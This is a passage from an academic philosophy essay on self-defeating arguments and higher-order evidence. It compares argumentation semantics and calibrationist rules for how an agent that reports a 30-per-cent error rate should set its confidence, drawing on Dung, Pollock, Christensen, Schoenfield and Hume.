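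Dung had reservations about this result. At the end of his 1995 paper, he gave the same two-argument graph as an open problem and remarked that one could argue for accepting the second argument because the first defeats itself. Baumann and colleagues took up the suggestion, comparing a self-attacking argument to a zombie, which is there but can do no harm. They ask why a set of arguments should have to defend itself against an attacker that nobody could accept.

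Their replacement for admissibility uses what they call the reduct of a graph F by a set E, written Fᴱ, which is what remains after removing E and everything E attacks. E is weakly admissible if it is conflict-free and none of its attackers belongs to any weakly admissible set of Fᴱ. The definition refers to itself, but each step applies it to a smaller graph, so the process ends. Testing {P} means removing P, which leaves R, still attacking itself. The only weakly admissible set of that smaller graph is the empty one, so R belongs to none. {P} is therefore weakly admissible.

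Two older alternatives to Dung's semantics also select {P}. Stage semantics selects a conflict-free set that, together with the arguments it attacks, covers as much of the graph as possible. Here that set is {P}, because the only other conflict-free set is the empty set, which covers nothing. CF2 semantics divides the graph into groups of arguments that attack one another, directly or through a chain, and follows the arrows from group to group. In each group it selects a largest conflict-free set from the arguments that earlier selections have not attacked. R forms its own group, which contains nothing conflict-free to select, so no selected argument attacks P.

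### The witness who discredits himself

Prakken and Horty describe a witness, John, who says that he is not credible and that the suspect hit the victim. These two statements are related in the same way as R and P, so each semantics corresponds to a view about how a court should treat John.

A court that followed weak admissibility would believe John about the suspect. Baumann and colleagues prove that deleting every self-attacking argument from a graph leaves its weakly admissible sets unchanged, so the court would treat John exactly as if he had never mentioned his credibility. Prakken and Horty find it counterintuitive to rely on the word of someone who says he is unreliable, and there is a good argument for their view. If John's admission is true, his word about the suspect is worth little, and if it is false, he has just told the court something false about himself. Either way, he is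 a worse witness than someone who made no such admission.

A further difficulty for this approach is that broadening the report can make it harmless, and it is hard to see why it should. If an agent says that all its conclusions except this one are unreliable, R does not attack itself and P fails, but if the agent drops the exception, R attacks itself and P recovers completely.

But there is also a case against letting self-attacking arguments keep their force. Suppose a stranger in the public gallery shouts that nobody's word is worth anything, his own included. His argument attacks itself and the testimony of every witness in the trial. Under grounded or preferred semantics it is undecided, so all the testimony becomes undecided too, unless someone has an independent argument against him. This happens even though the stranger has established nothing. Most people would ignore him and hesitate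 over John, and the obvious difference is that John was talking about himself. An argument graph does not record who is speaking, so it represents both cases with the same arrows. The agent in the running case resembles John, so suspending judgement is the more reasonable of the two verdicts.

### Pollock's changes of mind

Pollock changed his treatment of self-defeating arguments more than once, for reasons that bear directly on R. In his 1987 system, a self-defeating argument could neither be accepted nor prevent another argument from being accepted. This was partly for a technical reason. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so anyone with reasons for two conflicting claims can build an argument for any conclusion. Caminada (2006) illustrates this in *A formal account of Socratic-style argumentation* with a man who is probably a bachelor, because he goes out with his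 friends every night, and probably married, because he wears a ring. It follows that he is both married and not married, and therefore that the earth is flat. If such an argument could block others, any ordinary conflict between reasons would leave people with nothing to believe.

The 1987 rule works badly in John's case. Prakken and Horty point out that the argument "John says he is not credible, so he is not credible" has only one attacker, the longer argument that extends it to conclude that his word lends no support. The longer argument defeats itself, so the rule prevents it from defeating other arguments. Under the rule, we therefore accept that John is not credible but not that his word lends no support, and we still believe what he says about the suspect.

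Pollock came to reject such results because of a stranger example. Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but he is known to become unreliable around pink elephants. His statement is a reason to think that the elephant looks pink, which is a reason to think that it is pink, which is a reason not to trust his statement. Pollock thought it unreasonable to accept even that the elephant looks pink. He also held that anyone who may accept a claim may accept what follows from it deductively, a principle the earlier treatment violated.

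Pollock's new proposal considered all the ways of marking the steps of an argument as defeated or undefeated that fit the rules of defeat. For Robert's elephant, as for R, there is no consistent way to mark every step. Pollock therefore allowed gaps only where they are unavoidable, and counted a step as undefeated only if every such marking makes it so. Neither John's admission nor his testimony about the suspect passes this test. The flat-earth argument cannot block other arguments, because each marking rejects one of the two conflicting claims it depends on. Hadassa Jakobovits later proved that this proposal is equivalent to Dung's preferred semantics. Caminada found that the problem returns if both of the conflicting claims rest on self-defeating sources, because both then stay unmarked and the absurd argument built from them can block others again.

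Pollock revised the theory once more in 2009, because its results depended too much on the number of arguments in a circle. Suppose Albert says that the suspect hit the victim and Donald denies it. If Albert and Bob call each other unreliable, the question is left undecided under preferred semantics. If Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable and Carole calls Albert unreliable, Donald's denial is accepted. Pollock saw no good reason for the difference. Trevor Bench-Capon has replied that the difference is justified, because a circle with an even number of attacks is a dilemma and one with an odd number is a paradox. R's attack on itself is the smallest odd circle, and it behaves like a paradox because neither label fits R.

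Horty represents undercutting in a related way in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default is a rule that one follows unless something interferes, such as "if a thing looks red, conclude that it is red". Horty allows defaults about defaults, including rules that conclude that another rule is excluded. A rule that excludes itself leaves the agent no consistent way to reason, just as the graph of P and R has no stable extension. If the agent follows the rule, it is excluded, but if the agent doesn't follow it, nothing excludes it and the agent should have followed it. Pollock had noticed the same problem in an earlier default logic and considered it a clear counterexample to that logic, since it would mean either that nothing is justified, including the facts one started with, or that everything is. Knoks has since used formal tools of this sort to model rules that count against themselves.

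### Using the agent's words against it

A critic can use an agent's report against the agent without believing it. Caminada traces this way of arguing to Socrates, who led people to contradict themselves without taking a position of his own, and he thinks formal systems have missed it. He applies it to Robert's elephant. Prakken and Gerard Vreeswijk had suggested that one could still believe that the elephant looks pink, because the only argument against that claim is self-defeating. Caminada imagines questioning someone who believes it on Robert's word. She would admit that the elephant is then probably pink, and would next have to admit that Robert is not to be trusted. The questioner uses her claims without endorsing them, so he does not contradict himself, and Caminada argues that a formal system should not represent his argument as self-defeating.

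Caminada's solution is to add Socratic arguments to the graph, each of which may borrow only claims that appear in the argument it attacks. P contains no claim about the agent's reliability, so no Socratic argument can use P's own claims against it. R does contain such a claim, so a critic can reply that if the agent's conclusions lend no support, neither does its report. Nothing attacks this reply, so R is out, and P is in even under grounded semantics. Caminada proves that every self-defeating argument in his system has an unattacked reply of this kind. He regards this as an advantage because it defeats the flat-earth argument without a special rule. But it also means that the agent's admission has no effect on its conclusion, which is odd for a theory designed to hold speakers to what they say.

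### Can a self-defeating argument still remove justification?

An argument may undermine its target even if nobody can justifiably accept its conclusion. Silva (2015) argues this about intuition in *Epistemically Self-defeating Arguments and Skepticism about Intuition*, where "intuition" means a state in which something seems true independently of the senses, introspection, memory, testimony and inference. Critics argue that intuition is unreliable, that a source of evidence justifies beliefs only if it is reliable, and that intuition therefore justifies nothing. Defenders reply that people believe the second premise because of intuition, so the argument defeats itself.

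Silva grants that the critics' argument against intuition may defeat itself but denies that this would justify trusting intuition. A person who has good, unanswered reason to think intuition unreliable is not justified in trusting it, because that reason undercuts every belief that rests on intuition. This does not depend on the premise that only reliable sources justify beliefs. If the critics' argument also defeats itself, the person is justified neither in trusting intuition nor in concluding that it is worthless, much as the empty extension contains neither P nor R.

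Silva's result holds only if the reason for thinking intuition unreliable remains undefeated. This is at least possible in the debate about intuition, because some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people's intuitions changed with the order in which they considered the examples. In the running case, the only evidence of unreliability is the report, and R also threatens the report. So Silva's argument shows that R's self-defeat does not by itself clear P, but not that an unsupported admission is enough to block P.

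He also observes that an argument defeats itself only for particular people. An argument that Silva is not justified in believing anything defeats itself for Silva, but not for his readers. Similarly, R attacks itself only for someone whose only ground for R is the agent's word.

### Three variants

In the simplest variant, the report is exempt from its own claim, so R attacks P but not itself. Since R has no attacker, it belongs to the grounded extension, P is out, and all the semantics agree. This agreement depends entirely on the exemption. An agent may have good grounds for the exemption, as in the geography quizzes, but can also claim it without them. If the same faculty produced both the answers and the report, leaving out the arrow from R to itself only hides the problem.

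The doubt may instead rest on an outside record. Let O be the argument "a record of this agent's past answers shows that its conclusions are unreliable, so they lend no support". O does not rely on the agent's word, so it does not attack itself. It attacks P, and it also attacks R, since R relies on the agent's word. O is therefore in, and P and R are out. The agent's testimony about its unreliability is defeated, but O supports the same conclusion without it.

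The last variant adds an argument S, "the agent says that its conclusions are reliable, so they are". S attacks R by contradicting its conclusion, and R attacks S because S also relies on the agent's word. R still attacks P and itself. R now attacks every argument, so the grounded extension is empty. But {S, P} is admissible, because its members do not attack each other and S attacks R, the only attacker of either. {S, P} is also the only preferred extension, because R attacks itself and so cannot belong to any admissible set.

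The table gives the results, with ∅ for the empty set. "Weakly preferred" refers to the largest weakly admissible sets.

| Attacks in the graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | Weakly preferred, stage and CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R attacks P and R | ∅ | ∅ | none | {P} |
| R attacks P | {R} | {R} | {R} | {R} |
| O attacks P and R; R attacks P and R | {O} | {O} | {O} | {O} |
| S attacks R; R attacks P, S and R | ∅ | {S, P} | {S, P} | {S, P} |
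| S attacks R; R attacks P and S | ∅ | {S, P} and {R} | {S, P} and {R} | {S, P} and {R} |

Preferred semantics thus accepts the agent's claim to be reliable without any new evidence, which is a serious fault in a method for handling self-doubt. The claim wins because the agent honestly included R among its doubtful judgements, so R undermines itself. The last row of the table shows that if R had exempted itself, the two would have tied, and a cautious user who accepts only what all the preferred extensions share would have accepted nothing.

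Grounded semantics avoids this because it builds the set of accepted arguments up from those with no attackers, and S never enters that set. Baumann and colleagues mention a stricter notion due to Pietro Baroni and Massimiliano Giacomin, strong admissibility, which requires every defence to trace back to arguments that need no defence. S fails this test because its only defence against R is S itself. Grounded semantics is therefore the better choice for preventing an agent from arguing its way out of an admission, even though it gives a heckler too much power.

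### What the graph cannot express about a 30 per cent error rate

R is the claim that the agent's conclusions lend no support, which would be true if they were no better than guesses. Since the agent makes about 30 errors in 100, its conclusions do lend support, though less than if it made no mistakes. The graph can't represent this partial loss, because one must either draw the attack, which removes all the support, or leave it out, which removes none. An agent that is wrong 5 times in 100 would therefore get the same graph as one that is wrong 50 times.

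The arrow from R to itself is misleading in the same way, because it shows the report as fully defeated when it too deserves only reduced trust. The stalemate between P and R comes from treating partial discounts as complete.

Pollock tried to allow for degrees by giving arguments numerical strengths. In his theory of the mid-1990s, an argument is as strong as its weakest link. In Caminada's example, Mary looks as if she has a cold, which supports the conclusion that she has one with strength 0.8. Her kissing John while she has a cold supports the conclusion that he has caught it with strength 0.6. The whole argument that John has caught the cold then has strength 0.6, the smaller of the two numbers rather than their product, 0.48. An attack succeeds completely if the attacker is at least as strong as its target, and otherwise has no effect.

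These strengths do not produce a discount either. If P and R both have strength 0.7, R successfully attacks both P and itself, and the agent is in the same position as it was without strengths. If R has strength 0.69, its attack on P fails and P keeps its full 0.7. Prakken and Horty report that Pollock later explored theories in which a weaker attacker reduces the strength of its target without defeating it, though he did not seem sure that he had found the right one. He also refused to identify strength with probability, partly because probability theory assigns 1 to every necessary truth. People would then have been as justified in believing Fermat's conjecture before Andrew Wiles proved it as they were afterwards.

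Pollock had good reason not to let every admission of fallibility count as a full attack. He notes that people can set a rough upper limit on the reliability of almost any way of forming beliefs. Colour vision, for instance, is surely no more than 99.9 per cent reliable. If errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 10,000 colour judgements is wrong is more than 99.99 per cent. As in the preface paradox, one could then argue against each judgement in turn by supposing that the other 9,999 are correct and inferring that this one must be wrong. This reasoning would defeat every colour judgement and every other belief that people hold on fallible grounds.

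Pollock replies that each of these arguments undermines itself. A mistake somewhere was likely because there were 10,000 chances to make one. If 9,999 of the judgements are correct, only one chance is left, and a mistake is no longer likely. So the arguments fail, and the colour judgements stand. This seems right for colour vision, where the doubt about any single judgement is negligible. But the same reply would protect the agent's answers, since even if 99 of its 100 answers are correct, the remaining one is still more likely to be right than wrong. In a graph without degrees, each answer would then stand in full, although the agent should be only about 70 per cent confident in it.

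## Setting aside the doubted reasoning and choosing a new confidence

An agent that accepts a report of 30 errors in 100 has to stop relying on the doubted reasoning and then choose a new confidence. An argument graph doesn't help with either step. Calibrationism is the view that confidence in a conclusion should match the expected reliability of the reasoning behind it. In the running case, that means a confidence of about 70 per cent. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to explain what the agent may rely on in making it and why the result should replace the confidence its evidence supports.

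### Why reasoning cannot vouch for itself

Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes a case with nearly the same numbers as the running case. A source that Alicia rightly trusts tells her that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola were. Alicia infers, with 99 per cent confidence, that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that distorts this sort of reasoning. When she took it before at parties, she felt clear-headed, but 30 per cent of the conclusions she was very sure of were wrong. She lowers her confidence to about 70 per cent.

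Alicia's conclusion follows from what her source told her, so she could recheck the inference, see that it works, and conclude that the drug has not affected her today. That would be a question-begging dismissal, since a drugged person who repeated a mistake could reassure herself in the same way. Independence rules it out because she would be relying on the reasoning she was assessing.

Christensen proposes that Alicia treat herself as a measuring device and ask how likely her conclusion is to be true, given that someone in her condition has become very sure of it. He calls the answer her independent hypothetical credence (a credence is a degree of confidence). He thinks her final confidence should equal this figure, but he words the principle so that people who would give the figure less weight can also accept it.

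The new confidence need not be lower than the original one. Suppose someone hoping for a dry hike looks at the forecast data and is 50 per cent confident of rain, then learns that she tends to be too optimistic about the weather. She should become more confident of rain.

### Evidence, reasoning and bearing

Requiring the self-doubter to set aside her first-order evidence would exclude too much. Christensen imagines splitting a restaurant bill with a friend who is usually as good at arithmetic as he is. They get different answers, and he should not dismiss hers on the basis of his own calculation. But suppose he knows that she is bad at sums involving sevens, and the total on the bill has three sevens in it. He should take that into account, and he couldn't if he had to ignore the bill.

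Christensen concludes that Alicia must set aside the support her evidence gives her conclusion, which he calls the first-order bearing of the evidence on the conclusion. Setting aside only the particular thinking she did would exclude too little. What her source told her would still entail her conclusion, so an estimate that took this into account would again be close to certainty. She may still use facts about her reasoning, such as how clear-headed she felt or what kind of problem it was, as long as she does not assume that the reasoning was good.

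Two conclusions can rest on the same evidence but on reasoning that is not equally open to doubt. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor named Freny uses one blood test to rule out two diseases. Simple reasoning from the result rules out the first, but ruling out the second takes complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs statistical reasoning but not simple reasoning. She should stay confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease, but become much less confident that the patient doesn't have the second.

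Christensen proposes that Freny set aside the bearing of all her evidence on each question, and then take the evidence into account only through the fact that she reached a certain conclusion from it. A doctor in her condition is probably right if she ruled out a disease by simple reasoning, but may well be wrong if she used complicated statistics. This approach also means people don't have to list the evidence they are setting aside, which would be hopeless in a dispute over, say, what killed the dinosaurs.

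Christensen applies this solution to logical truths as well. Someone with a drug like Alicia's in her blood should be only about 70 per cent confident of a logical truth, even if she has correctly recognised it. The laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, so he accepts that people who take higher-order evidence seriously will sometimes violate those laws.

Suppose the agent in the running case answers "yes" when asked whether Lima is further east than Miami. Fairly clearly, it must not appeal to the map it remembers when judging how likely it is to be right, but it can use the facts that it felt 90 per cent sure and that the question concerned relative longitude, if it knows how it usually does on such questions.

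### Forgiving earlier mistakes

Thomas Kelly objects that Independence makes rationality too easy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, someone could do her first-order reasoning very badly, learn that she is unreliable, and adjust her confidence accordingly. If she must now ignore the first-order considerations, her earlier mistakes seem not to count against her.

Christensen replies that adjusting correctly to one piece of evidence does not make all of a person's beliefs rational. Someone who reasoned well and then adjusted has done better than someone who reasoned badly and then adjusted, even though both were right to adjust. This seems a good answer to the charge that calibrationism is too forgiving of bad reasoning, but it doesn't settle what the person who reasoned badly should now believe, and calibrationists disagree about that.

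### Earned trust and default trust

The encyclopedia credits Christensen and Katia Vavova with noticing that one can read Independence in two ways. On the first, which might be called the earned-trust reading, people must revise their beliefs to the extent that they lack good independent reason to trust themselves. On the second, the default-trust reading, they must revise only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

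Both readings tell Alicia to revise, because her record on the drug is a good independent reason for distrust. They give different verdicts when little independent information is available. Suppose a conspiracy theorist rejects almost everything one believes. Once one sets aside every disputed belief, hardly anything remains to show that either person is more reliable than the other. Earned trust would then require giving up most of one's beliefs because a single person rejects them, but default trust would not. Elga similarly points out that someone who doubted all of their moral beliefs at once, and so set them aside, would have too little left to judge whether those beliefs were reliable.

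If trust in a faculty has to be earned through independent evidence, scepticism follows even if nobody disagrees. To trust her memory, a person would need evidence from another faculty, such as sight, that her memory works. But she could not trust her sight without independent evidence that it works, so she could never start trusting any faculty. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, point out that collecting a track record would not help unless she were allowed to bootstrap, because she would have to trust some faculty to collect it.

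Sliwa and Horowitz therefore adopt a default of trust, and admit the odd consequence that a person who knows nothing about her reliability may be just as confident as someone with a great deal of evidence that she is perfectly reliable. Christensen prefers to say that people are entitled to some confidence in their own thinking, which evidence can raise or lower. Default trust is still a much better reading than the alternative, which would leave people with almost no beliefs. But under default trust, the agent in the running case has to revise only if its report is a good independent reason for distrust, and it is not obvious that a report from the doubted faculty is one.

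### Doubting every faculty at once

Independence can guide us only if we have some reasoning left to rely on after setting aside the reasoning in doubt. Christensen imagines a researcher, Hui, who volunteers to take a new drug that ruins both ordinary logical reasoning and people's ability to take account of being on the drug. She hears the facts about the birthdays and wonders what follows from them.

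She might trust her first impression because she can't be relied on to correct it. But she knows from earlier trials that first impressions on this drug are very often wrong. She might therefore ignore both the birthdays and the drug, but then she would be trying to correct for the drug's effects, and the drug impairs that kind of thinking. Christensen says that he has no clear idea what she should believe, and that Independence does not help because the drug impairs her ability to make the estimate it requires.

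Sliwa and Horowitz suggest that rationality may make no demand in such cases. Machuca, in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, explores a more sceptical possibility. Some people argue that natural selection rewards survival rather than truth, so we have no good reason to trust any of our faculties. This argument defeats itself, because we would have to use those faculties to follow it. Others argue that our faculties are probably reliable because true beliefs help animals survive, but this is circular, since we would have to trust the same faculties to accept it. Machuca tentatively suggests that the two arguments may cancel out, leaving suspension of judgement as the only rational response.

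An agent that is wrong 30 times in 100 about everything is in a better position than Hui, because its attempts to allow for its mistakes would usually succeed. It should still reduce its confidence further because they sometimes fail, but Christensen admits that he has no formula for how much. His example is a man, Isaac, who thinks that his country's president is a habitual liar but knows that he loathes the president. Isaac has reason to think that his loathing has affected both his opinion and his estimate of how far that opinion can be trusted. Christensen is sure that Isaac should be less confident than if his loathing had affected only the opinion, but does not know how much less, or whether Isaac's reasons for doubt ever run out.

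### Matching confidence to reliability

When the doubt is limited, the simplest way to choose a new confidence is to use a rule Roger White formulated, which Sliwa and Horowitz call Guess Calibration. Under this rule, an agent's confidence in its conclusion should equal its prior expected reliability on the question, where "prior" means estimated without relying on the reasoning that led to the conclusion. Expected reliability is an average of the possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. For example, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to have a reliability of 60 or 80 per cent on such questions has an expected reliability of 70 per cent.

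Roush's version takes account of how sure the agent was. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt, she writes an agent's reliability as a calibration curve:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here P(q) is the agent's confidence in q, and PR is the objective probability. The curve gives the probability y that q is true when the agent has confidence x in it. If the agent's confidence always matches this probability, the curve is the line y = x. Her rule that an agent should adjust its confidence to its believed reliability then amounts to moving from x to y. Suppose the agent in the running case is 90 per cent sure of "yes", but is right 70 per cent of the time when it is that sure. Then x is 0.9 and y is 0.7, so it should lower its confidence to 70 per cent.

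The Principal Principle requires a person's confidence to match what they believe the objective probability to be. Because Roush derives her rule from this principle, she can explain why people should calibrate at all, which she thinks other versions fail to do.

Her curve also shows that "30 in 100 of my answers are wrong" can be the wrong figure to use. Suppose an agent was 90 per cent sure of 60 answers and got 48 of them right, and was 60 per cent sure of another 40 and got 22 right. Overall, it got 70 out of 100 right. But it got 80 per cent of the first group right, so when it is 90 per cent sure of an answer, it should lower its confidence to 80 per cent, not 70. A report that does not distinguish confident answers from hesitant ones will make the agent too doubtful of some and not doubtful enough of others.

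The figure of 70 per cent also depends on the two answers being equally likely beforehand. In Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield gives the general formula for an instrument that reads either "yes" or "no". If p is the probability of "yes" before the reading, and r is the probability of a correct reading whichever answer is true, the probability of "yes" after it reads "yes" is:

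pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.7, this comes to 0.7. It rises to about 0.90 if 80 in 100 questions of this type have the answer "yes", and falls to about 0.37 if only 20 in 100 do. When r is 0.5, the result is always p. An agent that learns its reasoning is no better than chance should therefore return to the confidence it had before it started reasoning, which need not be 50 per cent.

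### The agent that misread its evidence

Guess Calibration makes no use of what the first-order evidence supports. Sliwa and Horowitz object to this with the example of Anton, an anaesthetist deciding between two doses of a painkiller. He correctly concludes from the medical evidence that dose B is right, while his colleague Anna wrongly concludes from the same evidence that dose A is right. Both then learn that they have eaten mushrooms that leave doctors only 60 per cent likely to choose the right dose. Under Guess Calibration, Anton should be 60 per cent confident in B and Anna should be 60 per cent confident in A, and they are equally rational.

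This seems even worse if nobody has eaten any mushrooms. Suppose the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, but a person with no reason to doubt herself misreads it and becomes 80 per cent confident that the claim is false. Guess Calibration would count her as fully rational.

Sliwa and Horowitz propose a rule called Evidential Calibration. If the evidence favours one answer, the agent's confidence in that answer should equal the expected reliability of the agent's educated guess that it is right. Evidence favours an answer if, given that evidence, it is rational to be more confident in that answer than in the alternative. The agent should therefore lean towards the answer the evidence favours, to a degree set by the news about the agent's reliability. Under this rule, Anton and Anna should both be 60 per cent confident in dose B.

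Under Evidential Calibration, the strength of the evidence does not directly affect how confident one should be. Anton should be 60 per cent confident in B whether the medical evidence supports it to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this with the example of mathematics, where a correct conclusion has the strongest possible support, but learning that one has reasoned badly should lower one's confidence no less than in other subjects. They add that people are usually more reliable when their evidence is strong, so its strength often indirectly affects how confident they should be.

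Roush raises the more practical difficulty that Anna cannot follow the rule, because she thinks the evidence favours A. She cannot work out which dose the evidence really favours from learning that she is 60 per cent reliable. She can lower her confidence in A, but she cannot know that she should lean towards B.

Christensen's own proposal, the Idealized Thermometer Model, has the same feature in its most developed form. In *Formulating Independence* he takes as the reading the confidence that the first-order evidence makes rational, rather than the confidence the person has actually formed. He does so because some people learn that their judgement is impaired before they have formed any opinion, and he thinks they should end up exactly as confident as people who get the same information in the opposite order. The person then asks how likely the answer is to be true, given that someone relevantly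 like her reached that confidence from her own evidence.

All these rules recommend 70 per cent confidence in "yes" if the agent in the running case has read its evidence correctly. If the evidence favours "no" just as strongly and the agent has misread it, Roush's rule and Guess Calibration still recommend 70 per cent confidence in "yes", while Evidential Calibration and Christensen's model recommend 70 per cent confidence in "no". An outsider who knows where the evidence points can use either of the last two to say what a better reasoner would have believed. An agent that doubts its own reading needs a rule it can apply to the answer it has, and Roush's rule meets that need.

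### Deferring to what is rational

Some philosophers think that a self-doubter should ask what it is rational to believe, rather than how often she is right. The two questions can have different answers. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye describes a doctor who has taken a drug that makes her miss important symptoms. She may reason perfectly from the symptoms she notices, but her diagnoses will still often be wrong.

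The principle that expresses this approach is Rational Reflection. If Cr is the agent's confidence and Pr is the confidence that is rational in its situation, then:

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

This resembles Synchronic Reflection, but the agent defers to the rational credence instead of its own. If it isn't sure what the rational credence is, it should adopt the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose Aisha thinks that, given her instruments, the rational credence that she has enough fuel is equally likely to be 99 per cent or 1 per cent. She should then be 50 per cent confident, as calibrationists would also say.

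A puzzle from Timothy Williamson shows that the principle can fail. Chloe is looking at a clock with no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is pointing to 20 minutes past, but she can't see its position precisely. She should be most confident of the true position and less confident of the positions on either side. Suppose she should be 50 per cent confident that it points to 20, and 25 per cent confident of each of 19 and 21. The same pattern holds wherever the hand is, so if it were pointing to 19, she should be 50 per cent confident of 19 and only 25 per cent confident of 20. Chloe can work all this out, and therefore how confident she should expect it to be rational to be in 20:

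| Position of the hand | Chloe's confidence in that position | Rational credence in 20 if the hand is there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.375 |

Chloe is 50 per cent confident that the hand points to 20, but she expects the rational credence to be only 37.5 per cent. She can tell that her confidence may be too high and can't be too low. Under Rational Reflection, she should lower her confidence, although 50 per cent is exactly what her evidence supports.

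The trouble is that Chloe knows something the rational credence does not reflect. It is rational to be 50 per cent confident in 20 only if the hand points to 20. If she supposes that 50 per cent is the rational credence, she can therefore infer that the hand points to 20, and should be certain of it rather than 50 per cent confident. Elga's repair, New Rational Reflection, allows for this:

Cr(A | Pr is ideal) = Pr(A | Pr is ideal)

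Here Pr stands for a complete set of credences that might be ideal for the agent. The agent defers to what these credences would be after adding the information that they are ideal. If the credences centred on 20 are ideal, adding this information makes 20 certain. If those centred on 19 or 21 are ideal, it rules 20 out. Chloe's confidence in 20 should therefore be 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, which is the confidence she already has.

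Some philosophers reject the puzzle because they deny that a rational person could be unsure, as Chloe is, what her evidence is or what it supports. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, by contrast, objects that even New Rational Reflection assumes too much self-knowledge. Christensen thinks the principle still requires deference to too many theories of rationality, because someone might give a little credence to a theory on which it is rational to believe whatever makes one happy, and she should not let that theory influence her beliefs about the world at all.

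Calibrationists have to reject the original principle anyway. Suppose the evidence in the running case always favours the right answer, so the agent errs only by misreading it. If the agent follows Evidential Calibration, it is 70 per cent confident in "yes". It also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the evidence favours "no", in which case it ought to be only 30 per cent confident in "yes". Its expected value for the rational credence in "yes" is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this mismatch as a mild and harmless form of epistemic akrasia. That seems right, since "yes" would still be the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, and lowering the agent's confidence to 58 per cent would make it less accurate.

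### The cost to a perfect reasoner

Horowitz and Schoenfield each make the more basic objection that discounting predictably leads a perfect reasoner away from the truth. Someone who always judges her evidence correctly can only lose by moving away from what it supports, however good her reasons for thinking she has misjudged it. Schoenfield explains the problem by considering the pilot before take-off, when the pilot thinks that her instrument readings will be relevant to whether she has enough fuel but the state of her brain will not. If the pilot chose the policy she expected to make her beliefs most accurate, she would choose to believe what the instruments support and ignore any news about hypoxia.

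The Brier score, on which lower is better, can measure the effect of lowering one's confidence in response to doubts about one's reliability. Suppose a perfect reasoner has evidence that makes "yes" 90 per cent likely. If she is 90 per cent confident, her expected score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², which is 0.09. If misleading news about her reliability lowers her confidence to 70 per cent, her expected score rises to 0.13. But an agent that is right only 70 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent sure does better by lowering its confidence to 70 per cent. Its expected score is then 0.21, compared with 0.25 if it stays at 90 per cent, which is no better than being 50 per cent confident in everything.

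Schoenfield responds by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Suppose someone needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late. The best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, because it would work if she kept to it. But the best plan to make is to leave at 10, because she will leave later than she plans. Likewise, believing what the evidence supports is the best plan to follow, and someone who always did this would not need to discount. But an agent that merely plans to do this will often misread the evidence, and will do better with a plan to discount.

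The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Horowitz. First, if we judge plans by the consequences of making them, the best plan might be to have a sandwich before reasoning, which is sensible advice but not a rule about what to believe. Second, the best plan to make may vary from person to person, so Schoenfield's distinction does not show that everyone should discount. We can answer the first objection by comparing only plans that specify how confident to be. The second is harder to answer, because an agent that always overreacts to bad news, and falls to 55 per cent confidence whenever it aims for 70, might do better to aim higher.

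In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield considers whether the conflict with accuracy would disappear if the pilot treated her own judgement like an instrument reading. The pilot would begin 50 per cent confident that her dial readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. Judging that they do would raise her confidence, and learning about the hypoxia would cancel the increase. People ordinarily respond this way to news that a thermometer is broken, and doing so raises no special problem about accuracy.

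Schoenfield argues that this account, as it stands, undermines itself. If it is rational for the pilot to be undecided about what the dials support, then by a principle like Elga's she should also be undecided about the fuel when the dials are her only evidence. In that case the dials alone support neither answer, and once she realises this, she can no longer sincerely judge that they support one.

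Schoenfield avoids the problem by separating how confident a person would be if she had to answer at once from how confident she would be after thinking it through. Before she does the calculation, the pilot has no idea what the dials support, but she expects that whatever she concludes will probably be right. Her conclusion is then new information to her, and the hypoxia gives her a reason to stop trusting that conclusion. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what ordinary people do, not as a theory of ideal rationality. It suits the running case well because, before working out the answer, the agent has no settled view that it could be wrong to abandon, and the answer it then reaches is evidence of a kind that is right 70 per cent of the time.

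## Weighing a report that comes from the doubted source

An agent that settles on 70 per cent confidence takes its own figure of 30 errors in 100 at face value. But it may have used the doubted faculty to arrive at that figure, so the figure may be wrong too. This may seem to require the agent to lower its confidence again, and then again because that adjustment may also be wrong.

### Hume's regress

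David Hume gave the classic version of this worry in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He says that people can make mistakes when they apply the infallible rules of mathematics. A mathematician trusts a new proof more each time he runs over it, and more still when his friends approve of it. Merchants lay out their accounts to guard against slips rather than rely on their skill at addition. Hume concludes that even in mathematics we have only probability, and that we should check each judgement against a record of when our understanding has deceived us and when it has not.

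That check is also a fallible judgement. So, Hume argues, reason obliges us to doubt our estimate of our own faculties too. Even if we decide that the estimate was good, this decision is only probable, so it weakens the original belief further, and we must then doubt the decision as well. He thought that nothing finite could survive endless reductions, so the result must be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

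Hume didn't think that anyone loses their beliefs in this way. Nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe, he says, and after one or two steps such reflections become strained and lose their hold on the imagination. He took this to show that belief belongs more to the feeling part of our nature than to the thinking part. On his view, then, the reasoning is sound and we keep our beliefs only because of our psychology, which would be a problem for an agent that wants to know how confident it ought to be.

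### Why the doubts do not multiply

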